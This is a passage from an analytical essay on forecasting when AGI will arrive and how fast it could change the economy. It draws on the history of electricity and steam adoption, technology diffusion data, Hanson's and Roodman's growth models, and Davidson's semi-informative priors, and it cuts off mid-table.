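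The data justify much less confidence than insiders express. Only 45% of the forecasts Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" came true. The rate in Mullins's data is similar. Of 423 forecasts, 152 succeeded and another 84 came true outside the margin. If half of those 84 were early, about 46% of all the events had happened by the end of the margin. When a technologist names a date without a probability, a reasonable starting estimate is a slightly under 50% chance that the event will happen by about then. The estimate should probably be lower for AGI, because most of Mullins's forecasts were about less radical things, such as population, energy use and the improvement of existing technology.

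The discount on the date itself is smaller. If progress runs at 0.65 to 0.75 of the pace an insider expects, the remaining time should be a third to a half longer. An insider's 2026 forecast of AGI in 2030 would then shift to 2031 or 2032. Reaching 2047, the LEAP superforecasters' median, would require multiplying the four years by more than five, and nothing in these records supports a factor that large for events that do happen.

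A forecaster may still have good reasons to prefer 2047. The pace of 0.65 to 0.75 comes from roughly the first year of a single scenario, and the delay will grow if the last obstacles to AGI are the hardest, as with Kahneman's textbook. But the evidence for that has to come from AI rather than from technologists' past errors.

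## How long do new general technologies take to change the economy?

Steam power took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity in Britain, and electricity took about 40 years in the United States. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy came to use them and that they prompted further inventions. Forecasters who expect AGI to change the economy slowly often have such cases in mind. The comparison is little help in estimating when AGI will exist, but it does help in estimating the delay between a working system and its economic effects. That delay would probably be shorter for AGI than it was for electricity.

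### Electricity in American factories

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Companies had been buying computers for years while measured productivity grew slowly, and economists disagreed about why. David argued that something similar had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and smaller shafts carried power from there to each machine. Electric motors were driving some factory machinery by the early 1880s. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* (Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, puts electricity's share at 10%.)

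Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. This saved some energy but changed little else, because the factory still had to turn a long shaft to run a single machine. The next step was "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a set of related machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one department without stopping the others. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of electrification, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

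Factory owners had a good reason to delay switching to electricity, because they had already paid for their old plants. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend $65, plus $25 to pay off the building and machines (the numbers are invented). The new factory is cheaper to run, but its full cost of $90 per unit is more than the $80 the owner would save by closing the old one, so he should keep the old one until it wears out.

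In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) give this as the main reason adoption was slow before the 1920s. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities began to sell it more cheaply. Its share of factory power then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

Productivity growth sped up at the same time. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions in a few industries.

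Changes in the labour market were another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers changed jobs. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together, helped by high investment. The 40-year delay therefore depended partly on a war and immigration law, and the same technology might have taken 30 or 50 years in other circumstances.

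### Steam power and the wait for a better engine

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam power added to British productivity, counting both the growing stock of engines and the falling cost of the power they produced. Steam had contributed very little to growth by 1830, when it had only just caught up with water as a source of power and engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

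In an earlier version of his 2004 paper, Crafts estimated that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect. In the published version, Crafts (2004) wrote that steam's effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Both figures correspond to the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

Steam was delayed mainly because the engine itself had to improve, whereas many owners of electric motors had to wait for better factories. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many users. For the same power, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century used 5 lb of coal where Watt's had used 12.5 lb, and by the early twentieth century the best engines used 2 lb. Engineers needed better boilers to reach high pressures safely, and scientists did not properly explain why high pressure helped until after 1850.

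AGI would by definition be capable when it arrives, so the wait for high-pressure steam corresponds to the period before AGI exists. A forecaster who allows 80 years between AGI's arrival and its economic effects because steam took that long counts this wait twice. Electricity is the better guide to how long those effects would take after AGI arrives.

Railways, which also ran on steam, had an effect much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in Britain's railways equalled 30% of a year's national output. Computers were quicker too. Crafts cites an estimate that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam had added to Britain's in any period. He suggested the real puzzle was why people had expected so much of computers so soon.

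### The investment that statistics miss

Part of the delay may be an error in measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that companies adopting a general-purpose technology must make investments that national accounts mostly leave out, such as new procedures, staff training and redesigned products. Measured productivity is too low while companies make these investments and too high once the investments pay off. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, like the letter J.

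Suppose a firm has 100 employees who together produce 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new computer system. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But those ten employees have produced a better way of working, a valuable asset that does not appear in the accounts. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, and statisticians may credit the computer with gains that the firm paid for the year before.

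Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the size of this hidden investment. If a dollar of computer equipment goes with a rise of several dollars in a company's market value, they treat most of the difference as the value of training, procedures and other assets that accountants have not recorded. In the published version (2021), they calculated that counting the hidden assets linked to computers would make US productivity at the end of 2017 about 15.9% higher than the official figure.

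The method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so a stock-market bubble would look like a large hidden investment. Forecasters also can't use the J-curve to tell whether a new technology will succeed, because productivity figures would be weak both early in a real transformation and if the technology were a disappointment. Weak figures are therefore poor evidence against AI, but it would be a mistake to count them in its favour.

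David reached a similar view of computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He argued that new skills, business methods, regulations and habits usually take decades to develop, and that companies waste money on ideas that fail. He called enthusiasts' typical error "technological presbyopia" (long-sightedness), because they see the distant future clearly but overlook the immediate obstacles. When progress then disappoints, other people dismiss the technology as hype. American productivity growth had picked up since 1997, about a quarter of a century after the first personal computers, though David warned that it might not last.

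### How long countries take to adopt an invention

Steam and electricity are only two cases, and economists chose them because they were important. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the delay across many technologies. It covers 15, including railways, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

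Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use tends to climb steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has levelled off. Comin and Hobijn worked out the standard growth curve from American data and fitted it to the other countries. For steamships and motor ships, they estimated adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

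The estimates are rough. In the working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but for 394 of these the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology's invention. They discarded those results and about 48 others that were too imprecise, and based their findings on the remaining 836. The average lag in that version was 47 years and the median was 35.

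The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries has shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. This trend ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

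| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Extending the trend to AI in a straight line gives impossible results. If the lag between invention and use kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's six years, it would reach zero for technologies invented in 1997 and be negative for any invented later.

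The newest figures are also too low to compare with the older ones. Fink and colleagues' 4G data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record was 14 years, and their average leaves out countries that adopt 4G after 2023. They also counted everyone within reach of a 4G network, including people who didn't use it. And 4G was much easier to introduce than the first telephone lines because it upgraded mobile networks that companies already ran.

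Solar power and electric vehicles show how much the measured lag depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues counted solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, when it was far too expensive for general use. Starting from the year it became competitive with coal would shorten the lag by decades. Likewise, AI's lag is already about 70 years if counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s, but close to zero if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

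An adoption lag measures when a country starts to use a technology, which may be long before the technology affects its economy. The internet's average lag of six years implies adoption in about 1989, when hardly anyone outside universities and research laboratories used it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. The average of 45 years therefore doesn't measure how long an invention takes to transform a leading economy. Nor is it a forecast for the United States, which has adopted most technologies much earlier than other countries.

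### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest use of these comparisons in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" broadly enough to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but at a pace that people and institutions largely determine.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which forecasters often treat as one stage. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms' general use of the tool is diffusion. The reviewer takes the paper to mean that most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions, with a few innovations, and that diffusion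 is still far off. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals using AI to make simple apps, and adaptation, when people change what they do because the technology is available.

A model can score well on a test and still make a poor product. Customers expect software to do the same thing every time, but language models don't behave that way. In a talk quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, one proponent of the framework says that some AI products failed badly because they broke this expectation, and that companies are still learning how to build around unreliable models.

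Separating the stages is useful, but it does not show how long each one lasts. The argument that AI will take decades to change the economy is based on the history of earlier technologies, so it depends on whether AI will face the same obstacles.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI belongs with earlier technologies. She accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but doesn't think this makes AI normal. The objection is logically fair, because the first years of an extraordinary technology could look much like those of an ordinary one. It weakens the forecast of slow adoption less, because companies may need years to reorganise around AI even if it is unlike anything before it.

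A more serious problem is that slow adoption today has two possible explanations. Companies may be slow to reorganise around a technology that is ready, as American factories were, or they may be right to wait because it is not good enough yet, as British mill owners were before high-pressure steam. Unreliability supports the second explanation. If unreliability is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up sharply once models become reliable, and today's pace would be a poor guide to how quickly companies would adopt AGI.

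Customers of an AI company can also often use an improved model the day it is released, without buying any equipment, whereas a factory owner had to buy and install each new motor. But quick updates only remove the delay in delivering the technology. A law firm that gets a better model overnight may still bill by the hour and have a partner check every page.

### Why people adopt AI faster than firms change

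Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots a few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 1900, 18 years after the first commercial power stations opened, electricity supplied at most 10% of American factory power. AI seems to be spreading far faster by these figures, but the first is a number of people and the second is a share of factory power.

A person can start using a chatbot in minutes on a phone she already owns, and she can ignore bad answers. A company has to decide which records the system may see, who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes, and then change jobs that depend on one another. An insurance clerk who drafts letters twice as fast does not settle claims any sooner if each claim still waits two weeks for a manager's approval. Factories similarly gained little from electric motors when they attached them to the old drive shafts and left the rest of the work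 unchanged.

A technology can be widely used and still have a very small effect on output. As an invented example, suppose half of all workers use AI for 5% of their working hours, and it makes them 25% more productive during those hours. A survey of all workers would show that 50% use AI, but total output would rise by only about 0.6%, which would be hard to detect among the other causes of growth in a single year.

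Surveys of firms have a similar weakness. A company can say it uses AI because one employee summarises documents with a chatbot, or because it has rebuilt its whole customer service department around AI. To compare AI with electricity, researchers would need to know what share of the work AI does.

Driverless taxis provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips four years after Waymo opened to the public. Waymo needed vehicles, depots and permission to operate in each city. Writing software needs none of these, which may be why Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code came much closer to the truth inside his own company, where programmers know the tools well and can change their own procedures, than elsewhere.

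There is less evidence on AI's effect on total output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for unmeasured investment linked to AI in 2018 and found that its effect on productivity figures was small but growing. That was four years before ChatGPT, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect now. If their theory is right, official figures may now understate AI's contribution, because many companies are paying for training and reorganisation that have yet to produce much.

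### What the comparison can date

The 40-year period for electricity began when power stations were already selling current, and Comin and Hobijn measure adoption lags from the year a technology was invented, so neither is evidence about when AGI will first exist.

Some definitions of AGI do include part of the later process. LEAP's definition requires commercial availability and limits the cost, so its forecasters had to allow time for developers to turn AGI into a product and bring the price down. But a system can meet this definition with very few customers, so slow adoption by businesses is not a reason to move the panel's median dates later.

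Adoption can affect the date of AGI indirectly. If businesses are slow to find profitable uses, AI companies will have less money to develop the next system. Users can also show developers what to improve. Cornish mine owners, who paid high prices for coal, used high-pressure steam engines decades before textile mills did. These effects might change the date of AGI by some years, but the history of electrification can't show how many.

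### Could AI do its own installation?

The best reason to think that AGI would affect the economy with a shorter lag than electricity did is that AGI could do much of the work of reorganizing workplaces itself, while electric motors could not redesign the factories they went into. Planning a new procedure, rewriting old software and training staff are all cognitive tasks.

How much AGI would shorten the delay depends on how much of the work it could not speed up. Suppose half of electricity's 40-year delay came from tasks that AGI could do ten times as fast. Those 20 years would shrink to two, but the other 20 would remain, for a total of 22. Even if AGI did its half instantly, the delay would still be 20 years. Nobody has measured the real split, but a large part of electricity's delay came from constructing buildings and power networks.

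AGI might also need less reorganisation to be worth adopting. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved only energy, which was a small part of most factories' costs. A system that could do an office worker's whole job could use the same email, files and software as the person it replaced, and the company would save on wages, often its largest cost. Companies could therefore gain a lot before they reorganised, and could gain more if they reorganised later.

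Large savings would also give owners a reason to scrap old equipment early. In the earlier example, the owner kept his old factory because running it cost $80 per unit, while a new one would cost $90 per unit in total. If AGI cut the total for a new factory to $50, he should replace the old one as soon as he could. Otherwise, a competitor with no old factory could undercut him. A business that consists mostly of software and office work could face such a competitor within months, because the competitor would have little to build.

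This argument assumes that AGI is cheap. If a system met LEAP's definition but cost five times as much as human labour, few companies would reorganise around it until the price fell. AGI would also be slower to change work that depends on physical equipment or legal permission. It could plan a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the hospital could not let it prescribe drugs until the law allowed it, and patients might still insist on seeing a doctor.

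## What do past growth rates say about a transformed economy?

Past growth rates can support a forecast of about 2% annual growth or of explosive growth this century, depending on how far back the forecaster looks. The richest economies have grown at a steady pace for about 150 years, but over 10,000 years world economic growth has sped up enormously. Both records help forecasters judge whether output could ever grow much faster than it does now, but not when AGI will arrive.

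### Defining transformative AI by growth

Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Because that is hard to judge, some forecasters instead use a threshold for the growth of world output. Ajeya Cotra's was 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) set it at 30%. The XPT question was whether, by 2100, world output in some year would be more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump wouldn't count. At 15% a year the economy doubles in five years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

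Statisticians can measure growth without deciding what counts as intelligence, but a growth threshold can miss the most important effects of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI's dangers, as expecting growth of 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, annual growth will never reach the threshold.

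The table shows the median answers that Hadshar reports from the XPT and the survey that followed it.

| Group | Growth above 15% by 2100, tournament | The same, later survey | "Transformative AI" by 2070, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 19% (16.9% among those who also took the survey) | 10% | 16% |
| AI specialists | 25% (five people) | 5% (23 people) | 15% (23 people) |

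The last two columns are inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as a year of growth above 15%, so both questions were about the same event, and the probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070. All three groups gave a lower probability for 2100, and the AI specialists' figure was a third of their figure for 2070. Some respondents probably reacted to the words "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the definition. The experts' figures therefore deserve little weight, but the superforecasters' answers were low however the institute worded the question.

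Superforecasters gave these low answers even though they thought AGI was likely. In the tournament, their median forecast was a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2100. If growth above 15% requires AGI, they expected such growth in only about 4% of the cases in which AGI arrives (2.75 divided by 74.8, a rough estimate because both figures are medians).

### How the starting date sets the base rate

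In modern records, world output has never grown by 15% in a year. Since 1900, income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year, and Davidson finds no sign that this growth is speeding up. Extending this trend to 2100, and adding a little for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, gives world output growth of about 3% a year or less.

Over the longer record, though, growth has accelerated. According to Davidson, it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. If that pattern held, another tenfold rise, to 30%, would take only decades.

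Ancient history doesn't contain a year of 15% growth either, so a forecaster who counts such years gets zero from both records. She gets a different answer from the longer record only if she counts the times that growth sped up, which happened after farming spread and again after industrialisation. She therefore has to choose what to count as well as when to start.

Davidson would rely more on the modern record for the near future, because its data are more recent and better, and more on the long record for distant dates. That seems reasonable, though it leaves a wide range of possibilities for 2100.

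Most forecasters predict growth close to modern rates. In a survey that Davidson reviews, experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average annual growth would be below 5%. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, which may have led them to base their forecasts on that period.

Forecasters who were asked specifically about AI gave similar numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong accuracy records, and 401 members of the public. The resulting working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private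 forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

Individual views of how much AI will raise growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12% a year to output for a decade, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by 2030.

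### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. In his simplest version, total output is a sum of terms that each double at a fixed interval:

output = a × 2^(t/T₁) + b × 2^(t/T₂) + c × 2^(t/T₃) + …

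Here t is time, each T is a doubling time, and a, b and c are the starting sizes. A fast-growing term can start tiny and still come to make up most of the total. For example, $1 growing at 10% a year overtakes $1,000 growing at 1% after about 81 years. Over time, the growth rate of the total rises from about 1% towards 10%.

Hanson preferred a version in which the change from one mode to the next can be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The change is slower when a is smaller, and a = 1 gives the simple sum. His best fit had three modes.

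| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | None in the output data |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

If another growth mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. The simple sum, which needed four terms, gives a doubling time of between about 18 days and four years. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year, which meets the XPT's threshold but not Davidson's.

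The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode ended after the economy had grown as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another measure of that growth gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tried including the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which gives 2072 or 2120. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

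These projections come from two transitions, and the data behind the first are very weak. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor". He had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. One was half a million people at around 750,000 BC, but the economist David Roodman later found that the density and land area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. With that figure, the population would have been larger than the roughly four million alive in 10,000 BC, leaving no steady growth under hunting to measure.

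Hanson's model also did worse after he published it. When he fitted it to data up to 1900, the simple sum gave a 35-fold rise in output over the next century and his preferred version gave a 22-fold rise, compared with an actual rise of 37-fold. His final fits imply that output should have grown about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the simple version and 2.7-fold in the preferred one, but it only doubled.

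### Roodman's long-run curve

Roodman, who worked for Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the same history without separate modes. The model of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has this equation at its core:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Y is world output, and s and B are numbers estimated from the data. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, for example because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If the first doubling took 20 years, the second would take about 14 and the third about nine. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 63 years.

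Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues, and ran thousands of simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the median history reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the same model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. (LEAP's superforecasters also gave 2047 as their median year for AGI, but this is a coincidence.)

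Roodman doesn't forecast infinite output, which is impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and could either grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resource depletion to a related model, output fell to zero instead of exploding.

The projected date depends on which data go in.

| Data used | Median year of infinite output |
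|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Preferred data, with older figures lowered to allow for error | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with older figures raised to allow for error | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Another economist's estimates of early incomes, ending in 2000 | 2022 |

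Roodman tested the effect of errors in the ancient figures by moving them all in the same direction, and the errors seemed to matter little. The test could not show whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps. His figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many later dates he assumed that income per person rose along with population, so his series shows incomes falling after the Black Death, when historians think they rose in Europe.

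The recent data are a bigger problem for the model. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the projected date from 2031 to 2047, so the projected explosion got only three years closer in 19 years. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 also implies growth of 6 to 7% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. Starting the same equation from 3.7% would delay the explosion until about 2069.

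In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The projection soon failed, as population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

Roodman's own tests show that the smooth curve leaves out something important. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the simulations based on earlier data, and since 1990 it has been unusually low. In the discussion of researcher Ben Garfinkel's critique, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, all of which may be over. Garfinkel doubts that any equation with one variable and a few fixed numbers could describe 10,000 years of history. Roodman replies that simple models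 can still lead people to question their assumptions, but concedes that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to an informal argument.

Their disagreement affects how much weight to give the last 150 years. Steady growth over that period is strong evidence against a smooth acceleration, which should have kept raising the growth rate, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's view, in which long periods of steady growth are normal and end abruptly.

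### Has the engine of faster growth stopped?

A sceptic can argue that whatever made growth speed up no longer does so. For decades the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at a constant rate, so each researcher now adds less. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly. Davidson considers stagnation a highly plausible outcome.

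Additive growth is another explanation for the slowdown. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found that additive growth fits the data better across countries and periods. If they are right, even steady 2% growth is too high a default for the distant future. But Philippon also found that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so it can change.

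Davidson replies that we know why growth stopped speeding up. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke this feedback loop. AI that could replace human workers in both production and research would restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more AI systems.

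This explains both the long acceleration and the steady century that followed, but it means the history supports the forecast only on the condition that AI can replace people. Past growth rates can't show when such AI will exist or how quickly businesses would adopt it, and adopting electricity took them decades.

### Could a few human tasks hold everything back?

Even very capable AI might not speed up growth much if some essential tasks still needed people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several economists' work on such bottlenecks, including models in which growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier work in which explosive growth requires full automation.

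Suppose machines do nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and every worker moves to the remaining tenth. If the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

Even if total output has a limit, it could grow very fast before reaching it. A tenfold rise over 40 years means growth of about 6% a year, but over 16 years it means more than 15% a year, enough to meet the XPT's threshold. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the tasks left unautomated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

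*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that the productivity gains from automating AI research are below the level needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though probably approaching it. Faster AI research would not by itself produce 15% growth in the world economy, which also depends on construction, energy and other physical work.

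## How is a base rate turned into a probability of AGI by a given year?

A forecaster can treat each year of AI research as an attempt to build AGI, count the years without success, and calculate the chance that an attempt will succeed by a given year. With 1956 as the first year, this method gives roughly a 6% chance of AGI by 2050, or 17% on optimistic assumptions, which is much lower than the probabilities superforecasters now give. The result depends more on how hard the forecaster thinks AGI looked at the start than on the 70 years of failure.

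Davidson (2021) developed this method for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and gets one update a year, covering only how much research and computing power have gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. This person has never heard of Deep Blue or ChatGPT. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

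### Why Laplace's rule gives too high a number

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Using the plain success rate would give a probability of 100% even after three days, which is far too confident. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

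AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had failed to produce AGI for 64 years. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021. If it doesn't arrive then, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, and so on. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

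The rule is too optimistic when applied to 1956 itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, since there had been no failures yet. But very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. This excessive optimism also inflates the 20% estimate for 2036, because 64 years of failure are not enough to cancel it.

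Another fault of the rule is that its early forecasts depend on the length chosen for each attempt. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 99% if each attempt lasts a month, but 83% if each lasts two years.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes.

| Input | What it means | Value under Laplace's rule | Values Davidson prefers |
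|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success one would have given the first year of effort | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle |
| Virtual successes | How firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate as failures accumulate | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start date | The year from which failures count | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on about 2000 |
| Unit of trial | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year, or a 1% increase in research or computing power |

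Virtual successes take their name from the imaginary success in Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1 in 100 chance per year and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1 in 200. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, and with 0.1, it falls to 1 in 1,100. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable. If the true chance were 1 in 100, 100 failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time, so they should lower the estimate noticeably but not drastically.

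With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over k years cancels as before, which gives a simple formula:

chance of AGI in the next k years = 1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

In Davidson's central case, N is 300, n is 64 and k is 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Before any failures, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 years, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about three centuries.

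The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if early years count for less than recent ones. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, would cut the 4.2% to 0.2%. But a year in ancient times brought far less technological progress than a year does now, so Davidson tried weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then adds only 139 to 220 failures, and the estimate is about 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable (at $1 billion), raises the estimate to 4.8%.

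### Where does 1/300 come from?

The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson uses four reference classes, and he considers the argument from each fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past achievements, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
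| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
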